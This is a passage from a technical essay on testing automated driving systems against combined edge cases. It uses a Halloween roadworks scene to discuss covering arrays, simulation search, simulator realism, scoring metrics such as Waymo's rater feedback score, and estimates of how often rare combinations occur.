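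Czarnecki suggests using the "reasonable person" standard from law to decide which hazards a vehicle should handle. If a hazard is reasonably foreseeable and a skilled, alert driver could handle it, an ADS should handle it at least as safely. This works well for single hazards, but it is harder to say which combinations are foreseeable.

### How many combinations there are

A list of 347 conditions gives 60,031 pairs (347 × 346 ÷ 2) and 6,903,565 triples (347 × 346 × 345 ÷ 6). Many of these combinations are implausible, such as a paraglider landing on the road in a flooded tunnel, but someone still has to rule them out. At one minute each, reviewing the pairs would take one person about 1,000 hours, and reviewing the triples about 55 years of full-time work.

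A single street is more manageable. The next table lists eight conditions for the Halloween scene, each with four values. The conditions and values are assumed, and the last column describes the scene itself.

| Condition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight | Dusk | Dark, no street lamps | Dark, street lamps on |
| Road surface | Dry | Damp | Standing water | Wet leaves |
| Lane closure | None | Cones | Barrels | Barrels and concrete barrier |
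| Object in the open lane | None | Cardboard box | Metal sheet | Ladder |
| Worker | Absent | Waving traffic on | Showing a stop sign | Standing near the lane |
| Nearest child | On the pavement | At the kerb | Hidden behind the barrier | In the road |
| Child's clothing | Ordinary | Reflective strips | Inflatable costume | Black |
| Dog | None | On a leash | Loose on the pavement | Loose in the road |

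Testing every combination of the eight conditions on this street, with four values each, would need 4⁸ = 65,536 concrete scenarios. But there are only 28 ways to choose two of the eight conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 448 pairs. Similarly, there are 56 × 64 = 3,584 triples.

Some combinations cannot occur. A child cannot hide behind a concrete barrier if the lane closure has no barrier, which rules out three of the 448 pairs. Excluding those three pairs removes 12,288 of the 65,536 full combinations from testing.

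If each simulated test takes 30 seconds, 100 computers could run all 65,536 combinations in about five and a half hours. With 16 conditions instead of eight, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations, and the same computers would need about 40 years. Even the smaller set would be too large to test with real cars on a track.

### Covering arrays

A single test of the Halloween scene covers 28 pairs of conditions, including ladder with darkness, ladder with wet leaves, and darkness with black clothing. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t conditions appears at least once. The nine tests below cover every pair of values across four conditions with three values each.

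| Test | Light | Object | Child | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | None | On the pavement | Ordinary |
| 2 | Day | Box | In the road | Black |
| 3 | Day | Ladder | At the kerb | Costume |
| 4 | Dusk | None | In the road | Costume |
| 5 | Dusk | Box | At the kerb | Ordinary |
| 6 | Dusk | Ladder | On the pavement | Black |
| 7 | Night | None | At the kerb | Black |
| 8 | Night | Box | On the pavement | Costume |
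| 9 | Night | Ladder | In the road | Ordinary |

The nine tests, out of 81 possible full combinations, include each of the 54 pairs exactly once but only 36 of the 108 triples. No test has a ladder and a child in black at night, although every pair of those three conditions appears in some test. A vehicle could pass all nine tests and still fail when all three occur together.

The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all possible combinations of values for any t conditions that appear in at least one test. The nine tests have a 2-way coverage of 100% and a 3-way coverage of 33%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US standards institute NIST, points out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, even if nobody designed it as a covering array. A developer can therefore use NIST's measure to check existing tests and list the combinations they lack.

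A covering array for pairs of four-value conditions needs at least 4² = 16 tests, because any two conditions have 16 pairs of values and each test can contain only one of them. Covering triples takes at least 4³ = 64 tests for the same reason. The mathematician Charles Colbourn states the general lower bound as vᵗ, where v is the number of values per condition and t is the number of conditions in each combination.

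Eight conditions need more tests than these minimums. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 as the proven minimum for all pairs of seven four-value conditions, so eight cannot need fewer. A simple recipe gives 25:

1. Write the values of the eight conditions as 3 0 0 1 0 1 0 1.
2. Move the last digit to the front, and repeat until there are eight different rows.
3. In every row, replace 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0, leaving each 3 alone. Do this twice, which gives 24 rows in all.
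4. Add a row of eight 3s.

These 25 tests contain all 448 pairs, and the last one is the Halloween scene. A tool would still have to rework the tests that contain an impossible pair. On average, 25 randomly chosen tests would contain about 80% of the pairs.

A classification by the research centre SBA Research shows that 64 tests can cover every triple for at most six conditions with four values each, so eight conditions need more. A standard construction covers eight in 112 tests. It splits the conditions into two groups of four and pairs each condition with one in the other group. In the first 64 tests, paired conditions always have the same value number. These tests cover every triple except those in which two paired conditions have different value numbers, and another 48 tests cover the rest.

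Software tools often produce larger arrays than necessary. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,007 tests to cover all 4-way combinations of eight conditions with six values each, while the lower bound is 1,296. Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that NIST's ready-made arrays are sometimes substantially larger than the best known ones. According to NIST, the smallest possible size is generally unknown, except for arrays that cover pairs of conditions with only two values each.

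That exception shows why covering arrays do not work directly on a list of hazards. If each of the 347 hazards in the GOBI catalogue is either present or absent, 12 tests can cover every pair. But one of these tests would contain no hazards, and the other 11 would contain about 190 each, with volcanic eruptions, avalanches and falling rockets on the same road. A test limited to three hazards covers at most three of the 60,031 pairs in which both hazards are present, so covering them all takes at least 20,011 tests. An assessor therefore has to choose a few conditions for each street before building an array.

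### Whether six factors are enough

The case for covering arrays rests on studies of past software failures. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that one or two interacting factors triggered most of the failures, and progressively fewer involved three or more. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six. *On the covering array number of 3-uniform qualitative independence hypergraphs* reports that the studies included medical software, web browsers and NASA applications.

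If no failure needs more than six factors and the list has the right conditions and values, a test set that covers every 6-way combination will trigger every failure. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* recommends testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations for high assurance. Covering the eight conditions in the Halloween scene would take at least 1,024 tests for 5-way combinations, 4,096 for 6-way and 16,384 for 7-way.

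The limit of six may not carry over to neural networks. In conventional software, a failure often depends on a few explicit checks in the code, such as whether a file is empty and whether the user is logged out. A neural network instead adds up thousands of small influences. Suppose a network detects a child with a confidence of 0.95 in good conditions, each of eight mild conditions lowers this by 0.06, and the car ignores detections below 0.5. With seven of the conditions present, the confidence is 0.53 and the car responds, but with all eight it falls to 0.47 and the car does not. This failure needs all eight conditions, so a set of tests with full 6-way coverage could miss it.

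Real driving networks may not behave like this. A single strong condition, such as glare, can cause a failure, and the interaction between clothing and street lighting in the IIHS braking tests involved only two conditions. But no one appears to have published a count of how many conditions driving network failures involve. NIST describes the testing of systems that contain neural networks as an unsolved problem.

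NIST's main example from driving is a fatal Tesla crash, which it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The number of factors depends on how the crash is described, as it did for the truck in Ontario. Adding the car's speed and the driver's inattention would make six.

Continuous conditions such as speed add another problem, because a fault can lie between the tested values. An assessor who tests speeds of 15, 20, 25 and 30 mph will miss a fault that occurs only between 22 and 24 mph, even after testing every combination of those four speeds with the other conditions. Smaller steps help but require more tests. Using ten values per condition instead of four raises the minimum number of tests from 16 to 100 for pairs and from 64 to 1,000 for triples.

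NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues of methods for testing driving systems, in which tests with full 3-way coverage found every type of fault on a list. Search-based and random testing did not do so in all the experiments, though every method could reveal some faulty behaviour. The result supports testing combinations of three factors, but finding every type of fault on a fixed list does not show that a neural network has no failures that depend on more than three.

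Developers can also apply the count to training data. NIST quotes 2020 work by Gladisch and colleagues, who used it to find which combinations were missing from an image dataset and should be collected next. This may be the better use of the count for compound edge cases, because a combination missing from the training data is an edge case by Koopman's definition.

### Searching for failures in simulation

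A search can test values between the fixed ones in a covering array. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, a tool called Sim-ATAV. In the simulation, a car that relied on a camera and a neural network drove between parked cars while a pedestrian crossed in front of it, turned and walked back, as a child in the Halloween scene might run back to a friend.

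Tuncali and colleagues varied 16 conditions in a driving scene, including the colours of the cars, a pedestrian's clothes and speed, and fog. They reduced the continuous conditions to four values each, which left 31.25 billion possible combinations. A covering array of 47 tests included all 2,562 pairs of values.

They then scored each test with a number ρ, which is positive if the car met the safety requirement and negative if it did not. A value just above zero means a near miss, and one just below zero means a collision at very low speed. The search looked for conditions that minimised |ρ|, because these mark the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. It started from the most promising tests in the array, kept the colours and other discrete values fixed, and varied the positions and speeds by simulated annealing. This method makes random changes and keeps those that reduce |ρ|, but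 sometimes accepts one that increases it to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum.

Tuncali and colleagues gave each method 200 simulations per trial and ran 20 trials. The array followed by simulated annealing came closest to the boundary on average, ahead of the array followed by random search, and purely random testing did worst. In one test from the array, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the simulated car steered around it in time, so an assessor who recorded only passes and failures would have overlooked the test. Changing only the continuous values turned this near miss into a rear-end collision.

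*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested the planning and control software of Baidu's Apollo 6. The simulator gave the software every object's position, so the results do not cover perception. The tool excluded impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road, and chose each new scenario to add as many untested pairs of conditions as possible. It generated 15 outline scenarios and three concrete versions of each.

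Of these 45 tests, 39 revealed some problem, but only 5 (11%) led to a collision or close call. The tool then modified the tests by adding a vehicle timed to reach a point on the car's path just before the car did. Of the 273 modified tests, 130 (48%) led to a collision or close call.

The increase is partly a product of the method, because the tool was designed to cause collisions. Some of the 130 may be variants of one fault, and a few may have been unavoidable for any driver. But the results show convincingly that covering pairs produced varied situations, and that small changes in timing then made many of them dangerous. Li and colleagues also traced several problems to their causes. For example, Apollo sometimes failed to turn right because it had not changed lanes first.

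A search can only vary the conditions someone has given it. If nobody lists an inflatable costume, annealing won't add one. The results also depend on how realistic the simulator is.

### Experts, fleet logs and language models

Experts can identify dangerous combinations that no formula would single out. Someone who has worked on roads would know that a worker may step backwards into the open lane to pick up the ladder. Expert knowledge is also the best guide to which conditions affect each other and so need more than pairwise coverage. But experts tend to think of cases they have seen or heard about. Most entries in the GOBI catalogue came from recordings, which suggests how many cases experts miss.

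Fleet logs contain combinations that have occurred, including ones that nobody would have thought of. Shinde and colleagues propose labelling each stretch of a log with the driving behaviour and the conditions, then calculating which combinations the fleet has encountered. They leave this as future work, so there are no results yet. Logs are also limited to what one fleet has encountered. Czarnecki argues that human drivers with dashcams see a much wider range of events because there are far more of them, though their videos lack the lidar and radar data that a fleet records.

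Language models can suggest conditions that are missing from both the logs and the experts' lists. Hodge and colleagues built a system, which runs on a laptop, in which one model writes a scenario from a description of the machine and its surroundings and a second model criticises it. A simulator then runs the revised scenario and returns scores. The first model next writes either a variant of a scenario that caused trouble or a new one.

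The test used a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. Each method generated 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each one 50 times. It completed about 80% of its runs in the randomly generated scenarios and fewer in those from the language model. The model's typical scenario was a little easier than a random one, but the model produced more scenarios that were extremely hard. In the model's hardest scenario, a dense cluster of obstacles surrounded the starting point.

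This is encouraging but weak evidence for road testing. The scenarios varied only the tiles and the number, position and size of the obstacles, with no darkness, weather or people. The language model was also compared only with random placement, which is the easiest method to beat. A fairer test would compare it with a covering array followed by a search, using the same number of simulations.

Language models also make mistakes about the physical world. When Hodge and colleagues left out the description of the surroundings, the model created obstacles larger than the rules allowed. When they left out the description of the robot, it placed obstacles on the robot's starting point.

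### What testers say is missing

*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems or research how to test them. Of the follow-up responses, 58.90% mentioned a lack of diversity in corner cases. One tester wanted cases such as a fast car meeting a black animal in heavy fog at night. Another said that combinations of extreme situations were especially scarce, such as pedestrians suddenly crossing in a blizzard.

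The 58.90% matches 43 out of 73. It can't be a share of the 100 participants, because that would be a whole percentage. The shares for other complaints fit the same total, since 50.68% is 37 out of 73 and 30.14% is 22 out of 73. According to the paper, 27 people took part in the follow-up and each received several questions, so the 73 are probably answers, not people. If so, one person could have made the same complaint more than once.

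The figure also covers all complaints about the variety of corner cases, not just those about combinations. Only the two quoted answers clearly describe combined extremes, so the survey shows that some testers see this gap but not how many. People who had rated their current methods particularly high or low were also more likely to be chosen for the follow-up.

In the same survey, Liao and colleagues reported that 76.19% of responses about language models called the generated scenarios inaccurate. Such errors include cars that go from 0 to 100 mph instantly and a car that stops at an intersection while the text describes it as still moving. The percentage is consistent with 16 of 21 answers, so it is a rough indication at best. Still, it suggests that someone should review each scenario or run a physics check on it before counting a failure in it against the vehicle.

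### A set of tests for the Halloween scene

The methods work best together. For the Halloween scene, the 25 tests that cover all pairs are a quick first step, but darkness, the ladder, the child's position and the child's clothing affect each other too strongly for pairs to be enough. These four conditions have 4⁴ = 256 combinations. A known construction from finite geometry can produce 256 tests that include all of these combinations and also cover every triple among the eight conditions, before any changes to remove impossible combinations. A search could then start from the tests where the car came closest to a person, and vary speeds, distances and timing.

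Even these tests would miss failures that depend on the order of events. Waymo's car moved off in May 2026 after it saw an officer's signal and then lost sight of the officer. The outcome might have been different if traffic had hidden the officer first. If a list has only the entries "worker showing a stop sign" and "truck blocking the view", both orders count as the same test.

The assessor can fix this by adding a ninth condition for whether the truck hides the worker before the signal, during it, after it or not at all. The number of full combinations rises fourfold to 262,144, but the same construction still covers every triple in 256 tests.

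## Building and scoring the tests

Each of the 256 tests for the Halloween scene is only a row of values, such as "ladder" and "dark, street lamps on". Someone has to stage it, in software or with a real car, and then decide whether the car did well. A mistake in either step can lead to a dangerous car passing or a good one failing.

### Replay and physics simulation

Engineers can stage the scene cheaply with real sensor data by taking a recording of a night drive past a lane closure and inserting a ladder and a child into the camera images and lidar scans. The background is real, including the camera noise and the glare from the barrels. But the inserted child must hide the lidar points behind them and reflect the right amount of light from the headlights, because a child who is too bright makes the test too easy.

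A plain replay is also open-loop, which means the software's decisions do not affect what happens next. If the recorded car was moving at 25 mph and the software under test brakes, the next image still shows the view from a car moving at 25 mph. In a closed-loop test, the software's steering and braking move a simulated car, and the next sensor data depend on where that car ends up.

Engineers can turn a recording into a closed-loop test by reconstructing the street in three dimensions. One common method, Gaussian splatting, fits many small coloured blobs to the recorded images and draws the street from new positions. It works best near the recorded route. If the car crosses the centre line to pass the ladder, the simulator has to draw the barrier from an angle that no camera recorded.

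A physics simulator instead builds everything from 3D models and calculates how light and vehicles behave. The most widely used is CARLA, which appears in 45 of the 235 studies reviewed in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026). An assessor can place the child to the centimetre and repeat the test thousands of times. Computing time is cheap, but someone has to model the dinosaur costume, including how the fabric moves and reflects a laser. Many tests, including the tests of Baidu's Apollo, avoid that work by giving the planner every object's position, so they cannot show whether the car would detect the child in black.

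Artificial-looking images can also make a competent system fail. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared three runs of one driving system on a real road, three in a plain simulation, and three in a simulation with images from a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction. The system failed every run in the plain simulation and completed every run with the reconstructed images, which also brought its path closer to the one it took on the real road. The comparison covered a single scenario, but an assessor using only the plain simulation would have rejected the system for a fault that came from the simulator.

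### Simulators that generate sensor data

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates camera images and lidar scans together. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers control it by steering the simulated car, by placing road users and changing the road layout, or by describing what they want in words. They can switch a street from noon to night, add snow, or convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, so the model could probably generate most of the Halloween scene from a description.

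Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated data match real data. The generated lidar data are harder to trust than the generated camera images. Videos can teach a model what an inflatable dinosaur costume looks like, but ordinary video contains no lidar, so the model has to extrapolate the costume's lidar returns from Waymo's own sensor recordings, which may include very few such costumes.

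For generated data like this, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Some checks need only arithmetic. The beams of the lidar described earlier are 25 cm apart at 40 metres, so a costume 2 metres tall should get about eight rows of points, and the front edge of a ladder 10 cm high at most one. A generated scan with three rows on that edge would make the ladder too easy to detect.

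A stronger check uses a real costume. Someone wears it on a closed track at night while a test car records them. Engineers then generate the same scene in the simulator and run the same perception software on both versions. If the software detects the real costume at 30 metres and the generated one at 45, the simulator overstates how far away the car can detect the costume. A close match in daylight would not show that the simulator is accurate at night. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) likewise argues that being able to control and repeat simulated rain is not enough without comparing it with real data.

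General measures of image quality are a poor substitute. *SimScale* (2025) discarded reconstructed streets whose peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-by-pixel comparison with real images, was below 27 decibels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that limit allows an average squared error of up to about 0.002. Suppose the child in black covers 0.2% of the image and differs in brightness from the road behind by 0.1. Erasing the child would add only 0.00002 (0.002 × 0.1²) to the average squared error, a hundredth of what the limit allows.

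### Tracks and public roads

On a closed track, the sensors, brakes and wet leaves are real. A child-sized mannequin can move into the car's path on a motorised platform, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails. Track testing is slow, though. If each run takes 20 minutes to set up and drive, running each of the 256 tests once takes about 85 hours. A mannequin also does not hesitate or run back to a friend, as a child might. Real children can take part if the car stays still. In 2015, Google had children stand around its parked self-driving prototypes to give the sensors practice with Halloween costumes, as Korosec (2015) reported in Fortune.

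Track results go out of date as cars change. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, cars with automatic pedestrian braking avoided no collisions in night-time tests by the US motoring organisation AAA in 2019, but avoided 60% in 2025. In AAA's tests, high-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance and sometimes caused a complete loss of detection.

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives on an empty track while a simulator adds virtual road users. This would safely measure how the car brakes on real wet leaves for a virtual child, but it would not show whether the sensors would have detected a real child.

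Supervised driving on public roads does not rely on a simulator, but the assessor cannot arrange a particular combination of conditions, and some combinations occur only once a year, such as on Halloween. The safety driver also has to step in before a collision, so the test does not show what the car would have done. Engineers can rerun the moment in simulation without the driver's input, but the result then depends on the simulator.

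### How far to trust a simulated result

A simulator gives false confidence if its conditions are easier than the real world's, and false alarms if they are harder. A high rate of overall agreement with track results can hide both problems. Suppose an assessor runs the same 100 tests in simulation and on a track. The vehicle fails 11 tests on the track, and the simulator predicts six of those failures. It also predicts nine failures that do not happen on the track. The simulation and track results agree on 86 of the 100 tests, even though the simulator missed five of the 11 real failures.

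Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for benchmarks of paired runs that report each kind of disagreement separately. Little existing research approaches this standard. Of the 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and road, but only 61 used measures from at least two of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only three used all four. A study that measures only image quality cannot show that better images made the test verdicts more accurate.

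Official guidance addresses part of the problem. Guidelines from the UN's vehicle-standards body recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any claim about conditions the comparison didn't cover. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also requires physical checks, but its virtual tests may assume perfect perception, in which case a pass would not be evidence that a car can detect the child in black.

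### When there is no single right answer

Hitting the child is clearly a failure, but many outcomes in the Halloween scene are harder to judge, such as stopping 20 cm from the child, crossing the centre line to avoid the ladder, or waiting for ten minutes.

Near-miss measures record how close the car came to a collision. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 18 metres from a stationary child at 25 mph has 1.6 seconds. Minimum clearance is the smallest distance between the car and the other road user or object during the test. Both measures require the exact positions of everything involved. These are easy to get in simulation but harder to get from a road recording of something like a flock of birds.

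Traffic rules are easy to check automatically, but breaking one is sometimes right. Version 2 of NAVSIM, a widely used test built on recorded drives, does not penalise a car for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. Crossing the centre line would therefore go unpenalised if the human did so to pass the ladder, but so would driving into the closed lane if the human made that mistake.

Comparing the car with a careful human driver allows for crashes that nobody could have avoided. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use the term "false rejection" for failing a car in a situation that it could not physically handle. For example, no car doing 25 mph can stop in time if a child steps out 5 metres ahead. But the test should start early enough for the car to choose its own approach speed, as the dispute over the Santa Monica collision showed.

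Combining several measures into one score can rank a dangerous drive above a safer one. Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop tests in CARLA, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each mistake. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly. Under one version of the scoring, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 points, while one that finishes without hitting anyone but is penalized twice for driving too slowly gets 49 (100 × 0.7 × 0.7).

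Separate pass criteria avoid this problem if there are enough of them. Shinde and colleagues treat safety, compliance with rules, comfort and efficiency as constraints that all apply at once. By contrast, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) passed any car that stayed on the road and caused no front or side collision, so a car that stood still for the whole ten seconds could pass. They used AlpaSim, a simulator reconstructed from real drives, to test a version of Nvidia's Alpamayo that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. The modified version passed 262 of 300 scenes, against 252 for the original model. Seo and Joa also report how far each car strayed from the recorded path, but that would not reveal a car that had stopped on it.

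### Waymo's test of rare events

Human raters can judge paths that no fixed rule handles well. Waymo uses such ratings in its open dataset for end-to-end driving, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The dataset has 4,021 segments recorded with eight cameras and no lidar. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Each segment lasts 20 seconds, which makes about 22 hours in total, although the paper reports about 12.

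Xu and colleagues used written rules and a language model to search driving logs for rare events. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for its 2025 challenge, gives a figure ten times lower, but 0.03% is consistent with the mileage reported.

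The dataset covers most elements of the Halloween scene. Its 11 categories include construction, pedestrians and foreign debris. Some segments combine conditions, such as a construction zone during a marathon, but each segment has only one category label. The published scores therefore cannot show whether a system does worse when debris, construction and pedestrians occur together.

For each segment, raters choose a critical moment and three possible paths for the next five seconds, at least one of which is good. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults.

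The rater feedback score compares a system's predicted path with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. For a rated path with s points, the system gets

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

where e is the position error divided by the allowed error, calculated separately along and across the path, with the larger result used. At speeds of 11 m/s (25 mph) or more, the allowed error is 4 metres along the path and 1 metre across it at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. It shrinks by up to half at lower speeds. A path 6 metres too far forward at 3 seconds has e = 1.5, which reduces 10 points to 3.2. The final score takes the best match among the three paths, averages the two times and is never below 4.

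These allowances are generous for a street with a child on it. Suppose the best path scores 10 and stops 5 metres short of the child. A system's path that is 3 metres further forward at 3 seconds and 6 metres further at 5 seconds is within both limits, so it also scores 10, although it ends a metre past the child. The challenge page describes a slightly different rule, which uses the closest rated path instead of the best match. That rule would give a lower score if the raters had included a path that hits the child and the system's path was closer to that one.

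Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Poutine scored highest, at 7.986, among the 2025 systems that Xu and colleagues describe. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May, and Seo and Joa set the best published score, 8.135, in October. In November, the system in *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 8.005. Scores are improving slowly, but the averages hide weaker results on the hardest cases. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on "Spotlight", a set of difficult scenes that Waymo selected by hand.

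### Why a good path may not mean good driving

The rater feedback score is open-loop, because the system predicts one path and never drives it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. In the Halloween scene, a path that drifts 30 cm towards the barrels may score full marks. If the car drove that path, the next image would be taken closer to the barrels, perhaps from a position that is rare in the training data, and the next predicted path could be worse.

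An open-loop test can also reveal part of the answer to the system being tested. Waymo's raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to respond, and the system receives the car's recent speeds. If the car was braking for the child in black, a system could predict further braking without detecting the child. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a simple network given only the car's own motion matched the best open-loop results on the nuScenes dataset.

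Waymo has tested its score against closed-loop results. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), a simulated car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted. The ratings and the closed-loop measures agreed on the best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple measure of distance from the recorded path. If each choice was among three paths, guessing would give 33%. This is good evidence for the raters' judgement but little evidence for or against the generous allowances, because the simulated car followed the rated paths rather than the systems' own predictions.

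Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving systems. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Among seven systems, distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.36 with the Bench2Drive score. The negative sign was expected, because a lower distance should mean better driving, but the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst Bench2Drive score.

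NAVSIM's score, which includes collisions, staying on the road and progress, correlated much better, at 0.90 among eight systems. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety marks in NAVSIM but came fifth of the eight in Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison scores slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

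Bench2Drive is a simulation, so a high correlation with it does not prove that NAVSIM predicts driving on real roads. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes is built around one edge-case scenario. A system could therefore do well on all of them without meeting a ladder, a lane closure and a child in the same test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test with road users that react. To assess compound cases, both tests would need to include combinations of edge cases.

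### One test from specification to verdict

Consider a closed-loop test of the Halloween scene. All its values and results are assumptions for illustration.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Start | The car is 150 metres before the child, doing 35 mph, and chooses its own speed from there |
| Conditions | Darkness, wet leaves, a child in black standing in the open lane, a ladder 35 metres beyond the child, a loose dog on the pavement |
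| Values to vary later | The ladder's distance from the child, the grip of the road, the brightness of the street lamps |
| Pass criteria | No contact with anyone, at least 1 metre of clearance, no entry into the closed lane or across the centre line |

The car slows to 25 mph when it detects the barrels. It detects the child at 18 metres and brakes half a second later. On wet leaves it can decelerate at only 4 m/s², so it needs 21 metres to stop and hits the child at about 11 mph.

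Before recording a failure, the assessor should check that the car could have avoided the collision. From 20 mph, it would have stopped 3.5 metres short. The barrels were visible well in advance, and children are common on Halloween, so a careful driver could reasonably have slowed to that speed. The car therefore fails the test, probably because its planner chose a speed suited to a dry road.

If the car had swerved into an empty closed lane and missed the child, it would have failed one criterion to meet a more important one. The report should record both results, and human raters could then judge whether swerving was the best option left.

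### Removing one condition at a time

To find out which conditions caused the failure, the assessor repeats the test, changing one condition to an ordinary value and keeping everything else the same. In this example the car slows to 25 mph in every run.

| Change | Child detected at | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 m | 21 m | Hits the child at 11 mph |
| Daylight | 60 m | 21 m | Stops in time |
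| Dry road | 18 m | 16 m | Stops 2 m short |
| Ordinary clothing | 28 m | 21 m | Stops 7 m short |
| No ladder | 18 m | 21 m | Hits the child at 11 mph |
| No dog | 18 m | 21 m | Hits the child at 11 mph |

This failure requires darkness, wet leaves and black clothing, but not the ladder or the dog. The car copes with any two of the three conditions, so pairwise tests could miss the problem. Based on the table, possible fixes include better night-time detection and a planner that slows down more when the road is slippery.

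The ladder does affect the result if it is moved to 10 metres beyond the child. The car then detects the ladder at 40 metres, when the child is still 30 metres away, and starts to brake gently. By the time it detects the child, the car has slowed enough to stop about 3 metres short. It now passes the full test but fails when the ladder is removed. An assessor who tested only the most crowded version would have missed the fault.

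Removing one condition at a time can also fail to find a cause. Suppose the child in black is hidden behind the barrier until the car is 8 metres away. If the child wears ordinary clothing, the barrier still hides them until 8 metres, and the car hits them. If the barrier is removed instead, the car detects the black clothing at 18 metres and still cannot stop in time. Neither change alone prevents the collision, but making both lets the car detect the child at 28 metres and stop. When no single change prevents a failure, the assessor has to try changing two conditions at once.

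The method also assumes that the car behaves consistently. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most could pass a harder test but fail an easier one, and did not reliably repeat their manoeuvres. Their framework covers ordinary conditions without roadworks, so there is little reason to expect more consistency in the Halloween scene. If the car hits the child in 30% of runs of the full test, one successful run after a change means little, because it would happen 70% of the time even if the change had no effect. Ten successful runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the change had no effect.

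The IIHS braking tests provide a real example. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Subaru failed only one run, in which the mannequin wore reflective strips under 10 lux of street lighting. It stopped for the same clothing at 0 and 20 lux, and for the other clothing at 10 lux. This suggests that the combination caused the failure, but a single failed run could also be chance. The Mazda was also inconsistent, slowing less under brighter lighting when the mannequin wore white.

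In the worked example, the assessor should repeat at least the full test and the dry-road test on a track. The simulated car passed the dry-road test by only 2 metres. If the real car took 0.2 seconds longer to respond, it would travel another 2.2 metres at 25 mph and hit the child even on a dry road, so the failure would no longer depend on the wet leaves.

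## Estimating how often the combination occurs and what risk remains

A failure in testing matters more if cars often encounter the same conditions on real roads. The expected harm per mile is the number of encounters per mile, times the share in which the car fails, times the harm done by a failure. Impact speed gives a reasonable estimate of the harm, but the first two numbers are hard to estimate for rare conditions.

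### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

Assume that on an ordinary evening, 2% of the miles a car drives include a lane closure, 0.1% have debris in the road and 1% have children near the road. If the three conditions are independent, the share of miles with all of them is

0.02 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000002

or one encounter in 5 million miles. The general rule does not need independence:

P(closure, debris, children) = P(closure) × P(debris | closure) × P(children | closure, debris)

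The bar means "given". Tools and materials fall off work vehicles, so debris is more likely in a lane closure. If it is 5 times as likely there, and children are 10 times as likely to be near the road on Halloween, the three factors are 2%, 0.5% and 10%. Multiplying them gives one encounter per 100,000 miles driven that evening, 50 times the first estimate.

For a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50 miles on Halloween evening, the estimate that assumes independence predicts one encounter every 25 years, which a developer might reasonably decide not to address. The second estimate predicts two encounters every Halloween.

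Even so, most encounters with a closure, debris and children happen on evenings other than 31 October, without that date's costumes and crowds. With the usual number of children, the rate is one encounter per million miles, so the same fleet would have about 73 encounters over the other 364 evenings.

The true rate could be higher, because the closure in the Halloween scene sends children into the road and the factor of 10 does not include this effect. It could also be lower if the city suspends roadworks for the evening.

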